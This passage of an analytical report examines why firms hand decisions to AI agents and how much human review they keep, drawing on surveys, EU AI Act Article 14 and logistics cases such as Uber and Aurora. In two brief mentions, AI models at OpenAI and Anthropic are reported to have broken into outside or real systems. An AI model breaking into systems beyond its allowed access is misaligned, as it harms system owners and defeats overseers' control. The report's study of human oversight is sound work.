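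|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering standard stock under a spending limit | Usually, by canceling the order | Yes, against stock counts | The agent, within limits |
| Ranking suppliers by their risk of failure | Yes, until someone acts on the ranking | No, since most of the failures may never happen | The agent drafts and a person checks |
| Paying a supplier's invoice | Often not | Yes, against the order and bank details | The agent prepares and a person signs |
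| Approving a large business loan | No | No, since a default may take years | A person, with AI doing research |

*Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar division in supply chains, though it sorts tasks by the stage of the decision. People typically set the constraints and supervise when agents reorder stock or plan transport, while they typically check the agents' interpretation when the task is to identify risky suppliers.

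Sisodia's matrix puts seriousness and reversibility on the same axis, but how serious a decision is doesn't always match how hard it is to reverse. Trumpler and colleagues mention that Walmart uses agents from a company called PactumAI to negotiate with its many small suppliers. A signed contract is hard to get out of, but one small supplier's contract matters little to Walmart. By contrast, a bank can unfreeze a customer's account in a minute, but the customer may already have missed payroll.

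Ease of checking can also make human review either more or less likely. A reviewer works faster and more accurately when the work is easy to check, so review is more likely to be worth its cost. But software can do some easy checks too, such as matching an invoice to a bank account, so the firm may not need the reviewer.

When a decision is hard to check, high stakes can justify employing a reviewer without making the reviewer more effective. Suppose 1% of an agent's loan approvals are wrong, each wrong approval costs the bank $50,000, and a reviewer catches only 10% of them. Review saves $50 per loan, so the bank should be willing to pay $40 for it, even though nine in ten bad loans still get through. This is a good reason for people to make such decisions themselves, as Sisodia recommends, instead of approving an agent's.

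The matrix is advice, so it doesn't show what firms do. The best figure Sisodia cites on actual practice comes from a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, a British regulator. Financial firms reported some automated decision-making in 55% of their uses of AI but called only 2% fully autonomous. High stakes may be keeping people involved, but so may the law, because finance is heavily regulated. A use can also involve people very little and still not be "fully autonomous".

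The right amount of freedom may also depend on where in a supply chain an agent works. Trumpler and colleagues simulated the beer game, a training exercise in which each company in a chain orders stock from the next. More autonomy helped the companies upstream, nearer the factory, and harmed those downstream, nearer the customer. The overall link between autonomy and cost was weak, and the result comes only from a simulation, but it is a reason not to give every agent that orders stock the same permissions.

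### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act is the most prominent law that requires human oversight of AI. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the requirement as amended in July 2026. Providers, the companies that develop AI systems, must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. A provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer, the organization that uses the system.

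The people in charge of oversight must be able to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely, with a stop button or something similar

In Baum and Laux's terms, the last two are switches. The list contains no gate, so a high-risk system can act before anyone approves the action.

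Article 14 does bar anyone from acting on a remote biometric identification, such as a face recognized from a distance, until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each of them would catch 60% of false matches, and their mistakes were independent, 16% would get past both. The real share would be higher, because two people who trust the same software tend to make the same mistakes. The requirement also doesn't apply in policing, migration, border control and asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law, and a false match in those fields can do a great deal of harm.

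A system can count as high-risk if it is used in a sensitive area or as a safety component in a regulated product, such as a toy or medical device. *High-risk AI systems*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists eight sensitive areas, including critical infrastructure, education, employment and essential services. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a Commission estimate that 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

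Most freight work falls outside these categories. An agent that emails truckload prices isn't in a listed area, even if its quotes are often wrong, but software that ranks applicants for a warehouse job is, according to the European Commission's *Employment* page. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that the 2026 amendments also moved machinery out of most of the high-risk rules and left it to a separate Machinery Regulation. Article 14 will therefore probably affect warehouse hiring software more than warehouse robots.

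None of this binds high-risk systems yet. The amendments postponed the duties for the sensitive areas from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, and those for regulated products from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028. A system already on the market by the relevant date stays exempt until its provider significantly changes the design. The delay is partly because technical standards are missing. By October 2026 the European standards bodies had published only one standard, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline.

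### Whether a legal duty makes anyone look harder

A law can make review worth its cost to a firm that would otherwise skip it. In the earlier hiring example, each wrongly rejected applicant cost the firm $50, and a 50-cent review saved it only 40 cents on average. If each missed error also carried an expected penalty of more than $12.50, review would pay. If only one missed error in 10,000 led to a fine, that fine would have to exceed $125,000 for review to pay.

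But Article 14 sets no penalty for missed errors. It requires that people be able to oversee the system "effectively", without setting a coverage or detection rate. The cheapest way to satisfy an inspector may be to have a reviewer glance at each decision. At $30 an hour, a full minute of review costs 50 cents and five seconds cost about 4 cents. A five-second glance might well breach the Act, which also obliges deployers to appoint competent overseers, but somebody would have to prove the breach.

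Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that this will be easy. To show that a reviewer relied too heavily on the software, an authority needs to know what the right decision was, which is often disputable. A single wrong decision also isn't enough to establish bias. They see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty concerning automation bias as a duty to display a notice. Such a notice might not help much, since the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey who knew of past incidents were no more careful than the rest.

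The Act also gives much of the responsibility to the wrong company. Providers have to make overseers aware of automation bias, but deployers control the workload, training and working conditions that help to cause it. Even a well-designed screen may not help an overseer who has too many cases to review. Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards to draw on research into automation bias, and to hold both providers and deployers accountable. They also warn that a provider that fears liability might encourage overseers to reject too many of the system's outputs, which would hurt people the software had judged correctly.

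At least a firm can't escape the Act by adding a token human. DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* reports that, under the draft guidelines, a hiring system can be high-risk even if a recruiter formally makes the decision, as long as the system's output heavily influences who advances.

Transport law can be more direct, as in Japan, where traffic law stops a driverless service that has no supervisor, whatever the operator's reason for automating. But it doesn't limit how many vehicles the supervisor watches. Both laws determine whether someone is responsible and leave the firm to decide how much time that person gets per case. The reason for automating can affect that decision, because a firm trying to save on wages or race a competitor will want that time to be short.

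### Software that manages workers

The best international evidence on how firms govern automated decisions comes from a survey by the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. *Algorithmic Management in the Workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025) reports on telephone interviews between June and August 2024 with 6,047 mid-level managers in six countries, all at firms with at least 20 employees. The questions covered 15 uses of software, with or without AI, to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, such as setting schedules, tracking location and punishing poor performance.

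The adoption rates come from the OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, except the last row, which comes from TUAC's *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025). TUAC represents trade unions at the OECD.

| Share of firms using software to | United States | France, Germany, Italy and Spain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manage workers in any of the 15 ways | 90% | 79% | 40% |
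| Instruct workers | about 90% | 69% | 25% |
| Monitor workers | about 90% | 67% | 32% |
| Evaluate workers | about 90% | 35% | 11% |
| Monitor conversations and messages | 55% | 6% | 8% |

Nearly 90% of managers said their firm had at least one of these measures to govern the software: risk assessments, regular audits, guidelines, an ethics officer or board, a complaints channel, or consultation of workers. Guidelines were the most common, in 46% to 91% of firms depending on the country. Almost two-thirds of firms consulted workers, though TUAC complains that these firms mainly consulted managers.

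None of those measures requires a person to review individual decisions before they take effect. An audit might find that the software had been cutting the wrong people's bonuses, and a complaints channel might help one of them, but only after the cuts had been made. A firm with written guidelines counts as governing its software even if nobody has read them. The OECD says more research is needed on how well the measures work.

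Among managers whose firms used the software, 28% saw unclear accountability for wrong decisions, which was the most common concern. Only about 11% had no governance measure, so if the two figures cover the same managers, at least 17% had a measure and still saw unclear accountability. The other 72% may know who is responsible, or may never have had a wrong decision.

Article 14 can't have directly caused the gap between Europe and the United States, because the interviews took place more than three years before its duties apply to software for managing workers. Older European rules on data protection and labor relations are more plausible causes, and the pattern partly fits them. European firms used software to give instructions nearly as readily as American firms did, but were much more reluctant to use it to evaluate people or listen to their calls.

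Japan complicates this explanation because its firms monitored conversations about as rarely as European firms, under different laws. This is partly because they used less of this software overall, which the OECD links to a less digitalized business sector. After a crude adjustment that counts only firms with any of the tools, the share monitoring conversations is about 61% in the United States, 20% in Japan and 8% in Europe. Europe still looks unusual, but the four European countries also differ among themselves. The share of firms using evaluation software ranged from 27% in Italy to 40% in France, although both apply the same EU data protection rules.

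In every country, managers at firms without the software most often cited high cost as the reason. The second most common reason was staff resistance, except in the United States, where it was a lack of skills. These answers are a reason not to read the country gaps as a measure of regulation. Law could still have an effect, since legal compliance can be part of the cost and labor law can make staff resistance more effective.

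Adoption figures also don't measure oversight. If a law deters a firm from buying software that ranks its workers, a manager still ranks them, and the firm hasn't handed over any control. Comparing oversight among the firms that did buy it would require data on how often people overruled the software and how often it was wrong, which the OECD's published figures don't include.

### From 75% to 56% in a month

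Bad experiences with AI might lead firms to restore human oversight. In July 2026, 75% of respondents at organizations with autonomous agents told VentureBeat, a technology news site, that they let some changes to live software go ahead on automated tests alone, or were building towards it within a year. In August the figure was 56%, according to *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026). The share that expected to keep human approval rose from 20% to 42%.

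The 56% consists of 32% that already allowed such changes, but only for low-risk agents or changes, and 24% that were working on allowing them. Much of the fall could therefore come from dropped plans. Dropping a plan to remove reviewers keeps a firm's oversight from falling but doesn't increase it.

The two samples are only partly comparable. Both consisted of VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part. They were separate groups, so nobody can tell whether any firm changed its mind. People with the final say over AI purchases made up 53% of August's 140 respondents, compared with 44% in July. That increase should have pushed the figure up, because in both months these decision-makers were keener on unreviewed changes than respondents as a whole. Among decision-makers alone, the figure fell from 88% to 61%.

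Chance is unlikely to explain the whole fall. About 118 of the August respondents had agents, which gives a margin of error of roughly nine points. A difference in who answered is a bigger worry. The share using OpenAI's own testing tools rose from 31% to 59% in the same month, and it's hard to believe that so many companies adopted them over the summer holidays. *Enterprise AI is entering an evaluation gap* put unreviewed changes at 66% in an earlier round, in June. That figure may have a different base, but a rise of nine points followed by a fall of 19 seems more likely to come from changes in the sample than from changes in policy.

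Even if the fall is real, the survey doesn't connect it to failures. Of the August respondents whose organizations test AI before release, 61% had seen an agent or AI feature pass the tests and then fail a customer within the past year. Plumb doesn't report whether those organizations were the ones that kept human approval. Managers may instead have reacted to trouble at other companies, such as OpenAI, which disclosed in late July that its models had broken into outside systems.

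VentureBeat's July results point the other way. According to the headline of its *Agentic reliability and evaluations*, the companies most inclined to drop human review are those that a misleading test has already let down. This could be because companies that use agents most heavily have both more failures and fewer reviewers, or because removing reviewers caused the failures. Managers may also respond to a failed test by buying a better one, and a company that has just fixed its tests may trust them more than one that has never had to.

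Spending plans barely changed. In August, 30% of respondents expected human review to grow more than any other part of their reliability budget, compared with 31% in July. If twice as many firms plan to keep approvals but no more of them plan to put money into reviewers, each reviewer could have a longer queue. However, respondents named only the item they expected to grow most, so the amounts could still have risen.

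Individual cases give clearer evidence that failures can restore oversight. Uber put a second person back in its test cars after one of the cars killed a pedestrian, and Anthropic extended its monitoring after finding that its models had broken into real systems. Both failures were severe and became public. If a company's agent sends a customer the wrong refund, the company can apologize and change a setting, and it probably wouldn't add a team of reviewers.

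### When the firm rates its own risk

Someone inside the firm usually decides whether a task is low-risk, and that person may be the one who promised to speed it up. If the reason for automating a task affects the estimate of its stakes, stakes and reasons aren't really rival explanations for the level of oversight.

The earlier freight example shows why a firm's estimate of what an error would lose it matters more when the firm is in a hurry. Review takes a minute per quote, costs 67 cents in wages, and catches a costly error in 1% of quotes. Suppose the true average loss from an error is $300. If the delay loses the firm nothing, review is worth its cost as long as the firm believes the average loss is above $67, so it could underestimate the loss by three-quarters and still keep the reviewer. If the delay also loses it $2 of business, the threshold rises to $267, and the firm will drop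 the reviewer if its estimate is just 12% too low. Honest managers often make errors of that size.

Public documents suggest that large companies aren't very attentive to the risks of AI. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) read 539 documents from 200 of the world's largest companies and looked for any acknowledgement of 24 risks. They estimate that 62% of the largest 1,000 companies acknowledged none. Companies were more likely to mention a risk if experts considered their sector vulnerable to it, as the stakes view predicts. But even in sectors that experts called "extremely vulnerable" to a risk, most companies didn't mention it.

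As Saeri and colleagues acknowledge, a company may manage a risk well and see no benefit in mentioning it in its annual report, while another may publish a good statement and do nothing. Their findings also cover risks as broad as fraud and discrimination, so we can't tell from them how a broker would rate an agent that sends quotes.

Law limits self-assessment only in part. The AI Act itself lists the sensitive areas, so an employer can't decide that hiring is trivial. But a provider can judge that its own system falls outside the high-risk category, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must document that judgment and still register the system in an EU database. The Commission proposed scrapping the registration duty in 2025, but lawmakers kept it. In the original text of the Act, as Mishcon de Reya reproduces it, a system in a sensitive area always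 counts as high-risk if it profiles people. That rule should cover most software that scores job applicants.

Outside the listed areas, nobody checks a firm's risk rating. A freight company can call its quoting agent low-risk, and it may be right. Reversibility is a better test than the firm's own label because a customer or an insurer can ask how a wrong quote gets corrected and how long that takes, while an estimate of L is much harder for outsiders to challenge.

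## Do the reasons predict oversight? Comparing firms and cases

Two freight brokers might use the same AI agent to pay truckers' invoices, one to save on wages and the other because it couldn't find clerks. A wrong payment would cost both the same and be equally hard to recover. If the reason for automating affects oversight, the two brokers should oversee the agent differently.

The five views lead to different predictions about what formal oversight these brokers will keep. The cost argument predicts fewer reviewers and audits at the broker that automated to save on wages. The labor argument could mean stronger or weaker oversight at the broker that was short of clerks. A third broker, which automated for speed, should drop approvals but keep its audits. The stakes view predicts about the same checks at all three.

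They also differ on effective oversight. The brokers can have different rules under the attention argument, but it predicts that their reviewers will soon miss about the same share of the errors they see. If reviewers at both brokers catch only 20% of the errors in front of them, both brokers will miss at least 80% of their errors, however many payments they review.

Early differences may not last, either. The broker saving on wages might keep its reviewers through a cautious first year, then cut them in the next budget. The broker that was short of clerks might have hired some by then. An expensive mistake could lead either broker to restore checks it had dropped. Surveying each firm only once would miss these changes.

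### What McKinsey's high performers have in common

Few surveys cover both why firms use AI and how they check the results. An annual survey by the consulting firm McKinsey comes closest. *The state of AI in 2025* (Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,993 respondents in 105 countries, and *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,719 in 97 countries. Both reports single out "AI high performers", respondents who credit AI with at least 5% of their organization's operating profit and say it has brought significant value. They make up about 6% of respondents (109 people in 2025 and 92 in 2026).

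High performers pursue efficiency about as often as everyone else, but they are much more likely to pursue growth or innovation as well:

| Aim of using AI | High performers, 2025 | Others, 2025 | High performers, 2026 | Others, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 84% | 80% | 78% | 82% |
| Growth | 82% | 50% | 74% | 47% |
| Innovation | 79% | 50% | 65% | 49% |

In 2025, 65% of high performers also said their organizations had defined how and when a person needs to validate the AI's output, compared with less than a quarter of other respondents. This was one of the practices that best distinguished high performers, and they were more likely to follow it in 2026 too.

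The survey compares firms that profit from AI with firms that don't, so it doesn't show whether firms pursuing growth oversee AI more carefully than firms that only want to save money. If growth aims and human validation each help a firm to profit, both will be common among high performers even if the two are unrelated.

A hypothetical set of 800 firms shows how this could happen:

| Type of firm | Firms | Chance of being a high performer | High performers |
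|---|---|---|---|
| Pursues growth and defines validation | 100 | 18% | 18 |
| Pursues growth only | 300 | 6% | 18 |
| Defines validation only | 100 | 6% | 6 |
| Does neither | 300 | 2% | 6 |

Of the 48 high performers, 75% pursue growth and 50% define validation. Among the other 752 firms, the figures are 48% and 23%. These results closely resemble McKinsey's, and the high performers are again 6% of the total. Yet a firm's aim doesn't predict its oversight in this example, because exactly a quarter of both the growth-seeking firms and the rest define validation.

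McKinsey could check this by publishing how many growth-seeking firms had defined validation. Without that figure, anywhere from none to all of the ordinary respondents in 2025 who had defined validation could have come from growth-seeking firms.

Profit may also come before oversight, since a profitable firm can afford reviewers. Singla and colleagues report that high performers had deployed AI for twice as many uses as other firms, and that more than a third of them spent over 20% of their digital budgets on it. A firm with that much AI needs rules for checking it, whatever it hopes to gain. High performers also reported more harm from AI than others. This may only reflect heavier use, but it's a reason not to assume their rules work well.

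The survey's categories also fit the question poorly. McKinsey's example of efficiency is "reducing costs by automating workflows", and about 80% of both groups pursue it, so the cost motive barely varies between them. The survey doesn't list labor shortages or speed as aims. Strictly speaking, a firm has defined when people should check its AI's output even if it has decided that nobody needs to.

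A survey result from 2025 somewhat supports the view that past failures matter. Respondents were more likely to say their organizations were working to reduce a risk if it had already harmed the organization. The harm may have led the organizations to act, but heavy users of AI could also both experience more harm and do more to reduce risks.

### Authority and controls, without the reasons

S&P Global, a financial data company, asked firms what they wanted from AI and how much autonomy it had in their projects. *The AI and labor landscape 2026* (De Lima, Johnston and Malin, 2026) reports that 64% of respondents wanted more efficient processes, 59% wanted more productive employees and 24% wanted to cut head count. Respondents estimated that, on average, 22% of the projects they had invested in over the past year aimed at full autonomy, with no human intervention. In 31%, AI recommended actions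 and people made the final decision, and in 26%, AI could act under conditions set beforehand.

The report doesn't break down autonomy by aim, although both answers come from the same survey. If 24% of the 908 people who answered the autonomy question wanted to cut head count, S&P could compare about 218 firms with 690 others. Those groups are large enough to detect a difference of roughly 11 percentage points in, say, the share of firms with at least one fully autonomous project. The comparison would take little work, but it would cover only the autonomy firms aim for, and many firms that want fewer staff also want efficiency.

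Some figures fit the stakes view poorly. Identity verification is sensitive because a mistake can let an impostor into a customer's account. Yet 29% of respondents aimed to automate it fully, and another 28% to automate most of it with human oversight. A customer trying to log in won't wait for a reviewer, so speed may matter more than stakes here. Firms may also think software is better than people at spotting a fake passport.

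An interview quoted by De Lima and colleagues suggests that a firm's reason for automating could affect how much attention people pay to the system. Someone at an American financial firm described an AI agent as a model employee that would "show up every day and work consistently", and then named over-reliance as the risk. A manager who automated because workers were often absent may be particularly inclined to trust a system that is always available. This is only one interview, and none of the experiments on complacency tested the idea.

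On December 3, 2026, the accounting and consulting firm EY (2026) released its first survey on trust in AI agents, conducted with the research firm Oxford Economics. It covered 1,754 senior leaders in business and government. According to EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026), 41% said their organizations let agents make or approve material business decisions. Only 6% had the full set of controls that EY recommends, meaning they could monitor most or all of their agents, detect problems and recover from them. So at least 35% had given agents this authority without the full set.

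The 6% figure understates how common oversight is. Of the organizations, 52% used real-time oversight for most or all of their agents, and 65% could stop an agent immediately. An organization that monitors all its agents but can't easily undo their mistakes wouldn't count towards the 6%.

Organizations with the full set were more willing to let agents act without prior approval. For financial transactions, 54% would do so, compared with 33% of the others. For regulatory filings, the figures were 46% and 24%. These organizations may have replaced approvals with monitoring and ways to undo mistakes, so a survey that counted only approvals could understate their oversight.

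The replacement seems to work reasonably well. Among organizations that had seen an agent take an incorrect action, 77% of those with the full set said they had stopped every such action from taking effect, compared with 62% of the rest. The true gap could be wider, because organizations that monitor their agents badly don't find out about some of the errors they miss. But all of these figures are self-reported. In addition, 99% of organizations reported at least one problem or near miss in the past year, and EY didn't assess how serious those were.

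The closest evidence of firms' reasons in EY's survey is the benefits they reported. Time or cost savings were a leading benefit for 64% of respondents with the full set of controls and 39% of the others. But a benefit that a firm notices after buying an agent may not be why it bought it, and the survey answer combines time and cost savings.

Surveys differ on how much authority agents have. HFS Research and Genpact, a business services company, surveyed 545 executives and found that nearly 80% still ran agents in assisted or supervised modes, with people approving key decisions. If the same share applied to EY's respondents, at least a fifth would have people approving "key" decisions while agents made or approved "material" ones. Some firms may work like that, but the two surveys probably reached different firms and used words that executives interpret loosely.

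Executives' beliefs about oversight are no better a guide to how much of it there is. In one EY poll, 89% of senior leaders said built-in human intervention would always be crucial. In another, of 202 decision-makers at large American public companies, 85% of those using agents had some systems that worked without real-time human involvement, EconoTimes reports. The same company can fit both findings if it considers human intervention crucial but provides it by auditing an agent's work the next day.

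Several of these organizations sell help with the problem they measure. EY (2026), which announced in September that autonomous AI was outpacing oversight, offers risk consulting, technology risk services and audits. Genpact helps companies run AI systems. McKinsey advises firms on adopting AI, and it links human validation, among other practices, to its own consulting method. S&P mainly sells data and research, so it has less to gain from alarming readers.

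Commercial interests affect which questions surveyors ask, though they don't make the figures wrong. Pogorelec (2026), in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, reports another survey, in which 87% of 3,600 decision-makers saw a gap in approval and control. A seller of governance services can use a number like that in a pitch, but has much less use for knowing whether the client automated to save money or time.

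### What individuals want from agents

A survey provides some direct evidence that people want an AI agent to do more of a task when they expect it to save them more money. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults who had used AI before to rate one imaginary task from each of nine areas of life, such as travel, personal finance and work.

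The effect of expected savings was small. Each extra point of expected savings, on a five-point scale, was associated with 0.07 points more automation on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 0.47 for each extra point of trust. Someone who expected to save a great deal would want only about 0.3 points more automation than an otherwise similar person who expected to save nothing.

Individuals' choices are weak evidence about firms because individuals usually bear the results themselves. Someone who lets an agent book a cheap flight to a wedding keeps the saving, but also misses the wedding if the date is wrong. In a firm, a manager can take credit for the saving while a customer suffers from the error. Individuals also don't have to cut a wage bill or keep up with rivals that reply to customers in 30 seconds.

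People who want more automation don't necessarily want less oversight, either. After adjusting for other factors, Wheeler and colleagues found no relationship between how much automation people wanted and how much they thought they would need to work with the AI. One participant was happy for an agent to find appointment times but wanted it to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". But only one area in nine concerned work, all the tasks were hypothetical, and 62% of the participants already had a positive view of AI.

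### The logistics cases side by side

The logistics cases, by contrast, describe what real firms did, but they are few, and the firms' reasons are often uncertain.

| Case | Likely reason | Evidence for the reason | People kept | What changed later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C.H. Robinson, truckload quotes | Speed, partly labor | Good for speed, since replies took up to 20 minutes before | Account team sets strategy and gives feedback, but nobody approves quotes | No reported change |
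| C.H. Robinson, customs files | Mixed | Weak | Brokers check the agents' work | No reported change |
| Uber, self-driving test cars | Speed more than cost | Fair, but accounts conflict | One operator per car instead of two | A second person returned after a fatal crash |
| Amazon, warehouses | Cost | Strong, from internal plans | Technicians and staff who handle exceptions | Staff at one site do more monitoring and maintenance |
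| Aurora, driverless trucks | Labor, mixed with cost and time | Fair, but economists dispute the shortage | Remote assistants, and at times an observer in the cab | Observer moved to the driver's seat at a truck maker's request, then left when Aurora changed trucks |
| Kodiak, driverless trucks | Labor, mixed with cost | Weak | Observers on the highway but not in the oil fields | Plans to remove the highway observers |
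| Container terminals | Cost and fear of strikes | Fair | Control-room operators and maintenance workers | A union contract bars full automation at US East and Gulf Coast ports until 2030 |
| T2, trucks in Japan | Labor | Good for the shortage, weak for the firm's own motive | A driver behind the wheel | Plans to go driverless from fiscal 2027 |

The best evidence about reasons and the best evidence about oversight come from different firms. Amazon's motive is well documented, but there isn't good evidence of how many errors its staff catch. Uber's oversight is better documented than its motive. None of the eight cases includes error detection rates from both before and after the handover.

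The stakes differ across most of the cases, from lost profit on a bad freight quote to a death caused by a self-driving truck. Speed seems to go with light checking in C.H. Robinson's quotes, but quotes are also the task where an error matters least. The case therefore can't show whether the firm removed the approval because it was in a hurry or because the stakes were low.

Aurora and T2 are the closest match. Both run heavy trucks on highways in countries where the industry complains of a driver shortage, but only Aurora has taken people out of the driver's seat. The two companies have similar reasons and stakes but very different oversight, perhaps because their technology is at different stages or because their countries' laws differ.

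Changes within a single case are more informative, because the firm and the task stay the same. Uber brought back a second person, and Aurora added and later removed an observer, without any obvious change in either company's reason for automating, so the reason alone can't have determined how much oversight there was. It may still have had an influence, since Aurora might have kept its observers on the new trucks if it had been less keen to do without drivers.

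We can't learn how often each reason leads to weak oversight by counting rows in the table. Uber's operators became famous because someone died, and C.H. Robinson's agent is well known because the company promotes it. A broker that automated to save money and kept five good reviewers without publicizing it wouldn't have made the news, so it wouldn't be in the table.

### A test on matched tasks

A better test would record each firm's reasons before it adopts an AI system, because executives may remember them differently later. Executives would rate separately how much cost, labor supply and speed mattered, and say whether they would still automate if workers were cheaper, easier to find or faster. Researchers would also read the firm's internal business case. Whoever classified the reasons shouldn't know what oversight the firm had planned, because that could influence their judgment.

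The firms would all have to automate the same task, such as paying suppliers' invoices under $10,000. Researchers would match them on size, country, number of payments, the software they use, and how often they recover a wrong payment. The researchers should estimate the cost of an error from past losses instead of relying on each firm's own risk rating.

Researchers would then measure oversight 3, 12 and 24 months after the handover. By 3 months the firm should have fixed the early faults. By 12 months its reviewers will have got used to the system and managers will have had a chance to cut the budget. By 24 months some of the people who used to do the work by hand will have left.

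Researchers would measure coverage from the firm's logs and detection by planting errors in the agent's output. They should plant the errors before any filter selects what people see, so that the share people catch reflects the filter and the coverage as well as the reviewers' attention. An error would count as caught only if someone stopped it before the payment was due to go out, and the researchers would withdraw the rest before any money left.

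The number of firms depends on how small a difference the test has to find. Suppose researchers compare the share of firms that still require approval before a payment. They use the usual 5% significance level and want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference:

| Share requiring approval in the two groups | Firms needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 50% and 30% | 93 |
| 40% and 30% | 356 |
| 35% and 30% | 1,377 |

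A difference of 10 points would matter to customers and regulators, so 356 firms per group is a sensible minimum. Three groups, one each for cost, labor and speed, would need 1,068 firms. Comparing every pair of groups creates three chances of a false positive, and a standard correction for this raises the minimum to 475 per group, or 1,425 in total. If a quarter of the firms drop out within two years, the researchers would have to start with about 1,900.

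Mixed reasons make the comparison even harder. If only a third of firms had one clear main reason, researchers would have to screen about 5,700 firms to find 1,900 that did. They could keep the firms with mixed reasons by using the ratings for cost, labor and speed directly instead of sorting firms into groups. But if most firms rated all three about equally, researchers would struggle to separate their effects even with a large sample.

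Comparing detection rates takes fewer firms because each firm gets a score instead of a yes or no. Suppose firms' detection rates typically differ from their group's average by about 20 points, and each firm receives 100 planted errors. About 67 firms per group would be enough to tell an average of 40% from one of 30%. With only 20 planted errors per firm, each group would need about 82 firms, so adding firms is more useful than adding errors. Planting thousands of errors at a single company wouldn't help, because the same few reviewers would see them all.

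The pattern over time would help to distinguish between the views. If firms that automated to cut costs dropped more approvals but caught the same share of planted errors as other firms, their reason for automating would affect only formal oversight. If the share caught fell from 70% to 40% in every group, declining attention would be the better explanation. A gap between groups that opened only after 12 months would point to budget cuts. If the groups never differed, but firms with more to lose from an error caught a larger share, that would support the stakes view.

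Even in this test, researchers couldn't assign reasons to firms at random. Firms that automate for speed may also have younger managers or richer investors, and matching accounts only for the differences that researchers measure. Sudden changes in the labor supply could help, because researchers could compare firms that automated just before such a change with firms that automated just after it. For example, Japan's cap on overtime and the American crackdown on truckers' licenses both made drivers scarcer for reasons unrelated to how carefully any one firm checks its software.

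Recruiting firms would probably be the hardest part. A company that lets outsiders plant errors in its payments is likely to be confident in its reviewers, so a sample of volunteers would make oversight look better than it is. An insurer could reach more typical firms by making the test a condition of coverage. Taking part might also make reviewers more careful. Researchers could check this by waiting until month 24 to test some firms, then seeing whether they do worse than firms that had already been tested twice.
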